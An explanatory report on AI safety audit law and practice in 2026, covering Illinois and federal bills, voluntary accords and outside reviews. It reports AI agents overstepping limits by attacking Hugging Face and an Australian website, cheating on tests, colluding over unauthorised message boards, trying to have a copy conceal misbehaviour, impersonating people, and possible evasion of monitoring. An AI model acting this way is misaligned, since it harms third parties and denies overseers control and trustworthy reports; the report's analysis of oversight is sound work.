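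The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, where a determined auditor could mention the problem. But the Act does not define internal controls, and the ones it mentions concern who is responsible for carrying out the requirements, so another auditor could reasonably leave the problem out.

So the Act does not clearly require the auditor to tell anyone about the missing risk. If the auditor includes it in the report, the developer receives the report first. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the auditor might deliver it in December, ten months after noticing the problem. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

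The developer might redact the passage about groups. A developer may remove information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and several of these grounds could cover an unfixed weakness. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in the version they see.

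The auditor may not be free to warn the state voluntarily either. The Act lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors, with no exception for serious dangers. It protects certain employees of the developer who report a substantial danger to the authorities, but not the outside auditor. Anyone can report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but the definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control, rather than gaps in a framework.

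The warning could reach the state sooner in some indirect ways. If the developer assesses the danger from its internal use of groups of models, it must send the state a summary, normally within three months. A developer that knows about the problem also takes a legal risk if it keeps assuring the public that its models cannot carry out major cyberattacks. Section 10 bans misleading statements, so the auditor would have to report a material breach of that ban. But a developer that neither investigates the problem nor makes public claims about it could avoid both the summary and the legal risk.

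Illinois could fix much of this with a short amendment. The amendment could require the auditor to tell the state within a few days of finding a serious risk that the framework doesn't address, and exempt that report from confidentiality agreements. It would need to define "serious" so that auditors couldn't use a vague term as an excuse to stay silent.

### Whether self-written criteria reward vagueness

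A developer that writes its own audit criteria has a reason to promise as little as possible. An auditor can easily show that the developer missed a fixed testing deadline, but a promise merely to test "as appropriate" is hard to break. Illinois strengthens this incentive by allowing fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to comply with its own framework.

Suppose a developer breaks each specific promise with probability b in a given year, independently of the others. With k promises, its chance of a year without any breaches is (1 − b)ᵏ. If b is 5%, a developer with five promises has a 77% chance of a clean year, and one with 20 equally well-kept promises has only a 36% chance. The second developer may be much safer, but its audits will usually look worse. (These numbers are invented, and the "substantially complied" test would excuse some small breaches.)

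A developer can also change its framework. Under the Illinois Act, it must publish a major change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. A company that expects to miss a testing deadline could therefore remove the deadline first, and the auditor would have no missed deadline to report.

One argument for compliance audits is that they are feasible now. An auditor can check dates, logs and approvals without deciding how much risk society should accept, whereas few agreed criteria exist for an adequacy audit. Waiting for those criteria could mean years without any audits. Compliance audits would also show regulators what developers do, which would help them write better requirements later. These are strong reasons to start with compliance audits, though they give less support for relying on them alone.

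Another defence is that publishing frameworks lets researchers, customers and journalists compare developers and spot weak promises, such as when a company replaces a firm deadline with "as appropriate". This pressure may work well against vague wording, which anyone can spot, but it works less well when a framework leaves out a danger that outsiders don't know about. In the example above, only people with inside access know that engineers run hundreds of copies together. The auditor is one of the few outsiders who could point this out, but the Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to do so.

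An auditor who follows ISAE 3000 should also object to a vague framework that promises almost nothing, because the standard requires criteria that are complete and understandable. But the Illinois Act doesn't mention ISAE 3000, and the developer could look for an auditor with lower standards.

The federal bill addresses vague drafting more directly. The Department of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Developers' frameworks would have to meet these requirements, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's sponsors. How much this helps depends on the regulations. A rule that every framework must discuss cyberattacks would add little to the Illinois list of topics, but a rule that developers must test models the way they use them would catch the missing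 risk in the example.

### How the FRONTIER Act would test adequacy

Under the bill's adequacy assessment, a verifier who found the danger from groups of models would have to report it even if the developer had kept every promise. The verifier would send each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't delay or edit what the government received.

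The bill also sets deadlines for warnings between regular reports. If new information invalidates an earlier finding that the developer's safeguards were adequate, the verifier must report this within seven days. If the verifier finds that inadequate safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. An initial order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days.

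These deadlines start when the verifier makes a determination, however, and the threshold is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Treating this as a comparison of expected values, the safeguards are acceptable if

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe

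Suppose a model will bring benefits of $500 billion, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm. Under the formula, the safeguards are acceptable if the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%. One verifier might estimate the chance at 1% and another at 6%, and neither could easily prove the other wrong. A developer could also justify more risk by predicting larger benefits. Many people would consider a 4% chance of a $10 trillion disaster unacceptable whatever the benefits, particularly if the benefits went mainly to the developer and its customers.

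Department of Commerce regulations could make this threshold more precise. Each verifier would also have to submit its benchmarks and methods for approval before receiving a licence, so the department could reject unsuitable ones. But approved methods could still differ between verifiers, and a developer could choose the verifier whose method suited it best.

A verifier would have a strong reason not to miss problems. The department would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the scheme in Bova et al. that takes money back from auditors who miss unsafe behaviour. Both schemes have the same weakness, because the penalty applies only if the government discovers the miss. The department could also hesitate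 to revoke a licence if only two or three verifiers were available. Verifiers might also protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which could cause officials to overlook the important ones.

Lawsuits would add little to this incentive, because licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity could persuade good evaluators to enter the market, and it might not matter much for a small nonprofit, which couldn't pay the damages anyway. But lawsuits are a more serious threat to a large consulting firm, and the immunity would remove it.

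The bill would let the government order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding. This is the closest the bill comes to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. Repeat assessments would be more effective if a different verifier carried them out and the department randomly chose some of the findings to be reproduced, but the bill requires neither.

Developers would have 14 days to tell the verifier how they intended to respond to its recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. But the bill doesn't directly require developers to carry out the recommendations. The Secretary's emergency powers apply only to imminent catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore reject a recommendation about a serious but less urgent problem, unless the department's regulations required corrective action.

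### The bill's prospects

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill's referral to two House committees. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

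CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the bill, including independent audits. This was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI could still oppose other parts of the bill, such as the power to suspend a model.

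Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). According to a Politico report cited in the roundup, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

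A stronger bill could pass the House without Republican votes, but it would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Democrats have neither the 60 votes nor the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Losing Obernolte's backing could therefore leave the bill without support it will need later.

The rewrite also matters for Illinois. The original bill would stop states from enforcing their own requirements for outside audits of catastrophic risks, with no delay specified. But the first federal compliance audits would not be due until a year after the bill became law, and the first adequacy assessments until a year after the department licensed a verifier with enough capacity. If Congress passed the original version in early 2028, Illinois's audits could end just as they began, with no federal audits to replace them for up to a year. According to Lau and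 colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### Outside evaluation in Europe and auditor rules in California

The European Union has concentrated on outside tests of models. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. They may skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator.

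The code is more specific than the White House accord about evaluators' qualifications. They need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must test the model but don't have to examine whether managers followed the company's framework. The exception for developers that search for qualified evaluators and find none is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to offer terms that would attract more.

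The AI Act allows much larger fines than Illinois does. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Two Californian bills focus on the organisations that audit or certify AI. In their 2025 versions, AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that could certify AI developers. Certified developers would receive some protection from lawsuits. A register could make it easier to identify and exclude bad auditors, but it wouldn't specify what auditors should look for. Legal protection would make a vague standard more harmful, because a developer with an undeserved certificate would also be harder to sue.

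### The White House accord

The accord has four parts, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will then assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

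The accord improves on the Illinois law by sending the auditor's report to independent directors. The Illinois law doesn't specify who at the developer must see it. A duty to report to the board would have made it harder for KPMG's staff to keep their doubts about First Republic Bank from its directors. But the accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditor found.

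The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor or set minimum qualifications. A company could hire a consulting firm that it already pays large fees, or an evaluator that has never examined a company's internal controls. This criticism is accurate, though firms that sell AI audits have a commercial interest in making it, since a strict definition could exclude cheaper competitors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

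AP also reported broader criticism from Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who questioned putting so much faith in self-policing after recent hacking incidents involving AI models. His colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord more positively, as a balance between regulation and room for innovation, including in safety. According to AP, the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had committed to them.

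The government and the companies made the accord slightly more specific on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

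Under this timetable, the deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls the auditor will examine. An experienced auditor could use that month to push for precise standards. But it would then be judging controls against standards it had helped to write, for a client that could replace it. Neither the accord nor the new milestones require the company to publish the standards or the auditor's contract.

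## What outside reviews of AI developers have found, and when

In 2026, outside reviewers found several weaknesses in AI developers' controls before they caused any known harm. But the best-documented incident of the year became public because the victim disclosed it. This was an attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the published reviews came from METR, sometimes working with Redwood Research. The UK's government-funded AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models.

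| Made public in 2026 | Finding or incident | Who found or disclosed it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research | METR | No known harm |
| 19 May | Agents inside four developers could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments | METR | Before the July attack |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests at a record rate | METR | Before the July attack |
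| 16 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | After harm |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic | After harm |
| August | Agents created fake identities during an AISI test | AISI | During the test |
| Early September | OpenAI's agents took over an old wiki, months earlier | OpenAI reportedly knew for months | After harm |
| September | Agents breached an Australian government website in June | A developer admitted it | After harm |
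| 28 September | OpenAI's Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task | AISI | No known harm, but after release |
| 22 October | OpenAI's system for monitoring agents had several vulnerabilities | METR and Redwood | No known harm |
| 5 November | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July | METR | No known harm |

### Warnings before July

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, according to *Featured Research*, METR's dated list of its work. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that automating research with its models carried very little catastrophic risk. METR objected to the argument, so the risk could still have been low. But a reviewer can report that evidence is inadequate without having to prove that an accident is coming.

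METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had a wider scope. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' security measures. METR expected agents to become able to make such deployments substantially more resistant in the following months. It published this warning about two months after the assessment ended and about seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

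METR (2026) next warned about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in a test or using strategies that the task ruled out. The model cheated often enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement was the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

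OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless called the situation "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues dangerous aims its developer never intended. It reasoned that a company whose monitoring caught this behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour. That is plausible, but the incidents OpenAI caught can't show how many it missed. METR also warned that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and that pre-release tests could not rule this out.

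Two other public assessments in July looked favourable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad testing and work with outside testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated the model's cybersecurity capability as High and described the safeguards for its launch as the company's most robust yet. The attack on Hugging Face began two days later, during an internal test in which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. A good score for testing, or strong safeguards for customers, is little evidence that the tests themselves are secure.

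### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents to measure their hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to trick the program that scored their work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by a joint METR and Redwood team.

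Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI's account and the independent one were both published on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), more than six weeks after the attack.

OpenAI decided which dates the independent investigators would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether the planned repairs were adequate, as well as earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded what an auditor would most have wanted to know, which is why OpenAI's controls had failed.

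Within that scope, OpenAI gave the investigators much more access over time. It first invited them for two days, then twice more, for six days in total. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts covering nearly all of the agents on the main message board. Wijk and colleagues revised their report significantly after each return visit, so a review that ended after two days would have given a poorer account of the attack.

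They still could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour.

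Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the six days available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. A financial auditor would not normally let a client's staff summarise the evidence against themselves. The AI agents missed data and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

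### Incidents during tests and late disclosures

*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes an incident during AISI's own testing in which agents created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Anthropic's breaches of three organisations also occurred during tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* includes a report that misconfigurations by the outside testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. More outside testing could therefore cause more incidents unless the testers secure their own experiments.

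METR's president, Chris Painter, told U.S. senators about patterns of this kind across the industry when he testified on how to better anticipate such incidents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, an early version of OpenAI's Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated and harmed nobody. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the public version would probably behave better. AISI ran the tests before Astra's release, but the public learned the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. AISI may well have told OpenAI earlier, but the first customers did not have access to the finding.

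Other disclosures took months. By late May, OpenAI's agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonating one of its administrators. The public learned of this in early September, although Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known long before. The hacking of an Australian government website in June also became public in September. ITPro lists it among the admissions that followed the July attack on Hugging Face. If the companies had reported either incident promptly, regulators and potential victims would have had a specific reason for concern before that attack.

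### Whether earlier reviews pointed to the attack

METR's reviews in May and June described several things that happened in July. The May report covered groups of agents acting without permission, and the June review reported cheating, concealment and an attempt to involve another copy of the model. But these warnings were general, and one of the METR investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack had surprised her. The reviews also raised many other concerns, and in hindsight it is easy to notice only the ones that came true.

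The June review also concerned a model that made up only about 5% of the attacking agents. The rest were copies of the internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. A system that reviews models only before public release would have given nobody outside the company a reason to examine that internal model. The May exercise was better designed for this danger because it looked at how companies used AI internally.

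OpenAI's staff had more specific information. Several researchers told the investigators that since at least May, the models involved had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised message boards. METR's June summary mentions the attempt to instruct another copy but not the message boards. A reviewer who knew about them could have asked whether OpenAI's agents were isolated from one another. Asking might not have prevented the attack, because the experiments began only 12 days after METR published its review, so OpenAI would have had to act almost at once.

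### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

METR had very different levels of access in its reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive non-public data.

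In the second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its 15 July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This is the clearest case so far of outsiders questioning whether a warning should have been triggered before any known harm. METR published the finding just over 16 weeks after 15 July, a long delay in a field where companies release several models a year.

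*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the related investigation estimated AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could easily fall on either side of a threshold set at, for example, a doubling. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review, saying that from her reading of the investigation and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Readers can't fully check either judgment, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

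### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement about another threshold arose in February 2026, when OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated the model's cybersecurity capability as High. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating required extra safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. The group alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework and a California law (SB 53) that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

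OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have that ability.

The watchdog and OpenAI both accepted the High rating, so a better test of hacking ability would not have settled their dispute. Under the watchdog's reading, a compliance auditor would only have needed to check whether the safeguards existed, but under OpenAI's, the auditor would also have needed to judge how long the model could work on its own. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, which shows how uncertain that judgment can be.

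Experiments on financial auditors suggest that an auditor chosen and paid by OpenAI would probably have accepted the company's reading. But OpenAI could easily have clarified the ambiguous sentence before the release, and an auditor who noticed the problem could have recommended applying the stricter reading until the company did so.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations. The table summarises the terms described in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

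| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Model versions and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redactions |
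| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results and approved staff | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR may choose its own priorities within the agreed training run. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to a broader METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two organizations haven't settled the scope.

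As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. So none is a compliance audit, although OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. Goodfire's work is especially far from an audit because it will help OpenAI improve its models. thezvi also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

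The rules on interviews may matter most for early warning, because an employee might not report a problem that managers have ignored if those managers will find out. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

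Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could have delayed a useful warning. The METR and Redwood investigators learned from conversations with researchers that models had been setting up message boards since May. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or evidence of their own before publishing this.

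In its defence, OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to interview other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The agreements go further than its earlier policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. Some assessors will now also see training data and records of internal use. But a list of approved employees and no access to Slack are hard to reconcile with "employee-like access".

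### Who controls publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

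Both companies disputed parts of this description. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

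The terms of reviews published in 2026 varied more than these statements suggest.

| Review | What the developer could do | What reviewers could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers, May | Withdraw silently or redact its information, but not approve the report | Redactions METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approve METR's post | That OpenAI had this right |
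| Hugging Face, August | Redact non-public information | Whether it had removed anything important |
| Anthropic's misalignment report, 20 October | Veto or redact the review | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 22 October | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Anthropic's automated research, November | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and how much the findings depended on it |

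The reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring had some of the deepest access but also some of the tightest limits on publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got only a summary, more than two months later. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

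Confidentiality was reasonable while the vulnerabilities were unfixed, because publishing them could have helped attackers. OpenAI could also act on the full report without waiting for publication. But only OpenAI has confirmed the fixes, so outsiders still don't know whether the warning got the vulnerabilities fixed.

A developer can also influence a report without redacting anything. METR takes no payment for its reviews, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers affected its May report. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Wijk and colleagues also considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stood by their conclusions,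 and their openness about these pressures makes their work more credible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". They can also refuse a review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. By October, AISI had regained access, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #190*.

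Anthropic's first embedded assessor also has a commercial conflict. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will do the work, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to companies. NPR reports that neither company addressed this potential conflict in its press release. A reviewer that hopes to sell the developer's products has a clear reason to avoid a damaging report, although the developer could be lenient with the reviewer to keep its other business.

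Developers have a legitimate reason to worry about trade secrets, since an assessor might later work for a rival. Reuters describes a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but also tie up scarce evaluators and make it harder to compare developers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI and California's lawsuit

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety.

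The three researchers argue that the November terms OpenAI offers its assessors make it easy for the company to hide information. Mikita Balesni wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

These accounts could both be true, because a company can have a valid reason to dismiss someone whose criticism is correct. Without knowing what information the researchers shared, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with assessors. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating clearly what staff may tell an assessor and protecting those who follow those rules.

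California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. ITPro reports these claims, and no court has tested them yet. The 80 incidents could include many minor ones, depending on how the state defines a loss of control.

California already had some influence over OpenAI's governance. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents that a voluntary assessor could never obtain, though usually long after the events.

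### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

Researchers would need to know how many serious problems existed to calculate how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers found ten problems at one developer, they missed none if there were only ten, but 90% if there were 100. Researchers who study financial audits can count missed failures because a large company's collapse is hard to hide, but AI agents can misbehave for months without the public hearing about it, as OpenAI's did on the German wiki. California's figure of 80 incidents, even if correct, covers only those that somebody noticed.

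There have also been too few reviews, of too few developers, to judge how well the method works. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. Developers took part in 12, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Repeated reviews of the same two companies provide little evidence of how well the method works elsewhere. Even five independent reviews that missed nothing would be weak evidence, because reviewers with a 45% chance of missing a problem each time would still get that result about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

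The published reviews may not be typical either. Any of the four companies in METR's spring exercise could have withdrawn before approving the use of its information, without METR telling the public. None of the named participants withdrew before publication, but the option to withdraw privately could keep the worst results out of the public record.

Two teams could estimate the number of undetected problems by searching the same system and comparing their findings. If each team found ten problems, and five of those were found by both, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20. Together the teams would have found 15, which leaves about five undetected. This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Reviewers with similar methods tend to miss the same problems, so the true number would probably be higher.

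## Proposed designs for AI safety audit standards

Each outside review of an AI developer in 2026 had its own terms for access, scope and publication, and the developer usually had more bargaining power in negotiating them. Proposed audit standards would set many of these terms in advance. The proposals differ on who should set the terms and who should choose and pay the auditor.

### Stating what an audit can rule out

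Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four AI Assurance Levels. This would address the expectation gap by showing readers how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions from outside, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; deliberate concealment |
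| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of a model's internal workings; sample logs; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken policies in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
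| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections; several independently selected audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Levels 1 and 2 assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, so their near-term proposal would miss most deliberate concealment. In their appendix on financial audit, they note that audits have a weak record against fraud, and they advise either explicitly excluding some kinds of deception from the audit or paying for unusually deep access and testing.

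In January 2026, they thought only Level 1 could be achieved immediately. They expected Level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and thought the two highest levels might be ready during 2027. Apollo Research's four-month stay at OpenAI is long enough for Level 2, but that level also requires interviews with staff across several departments, and Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved.

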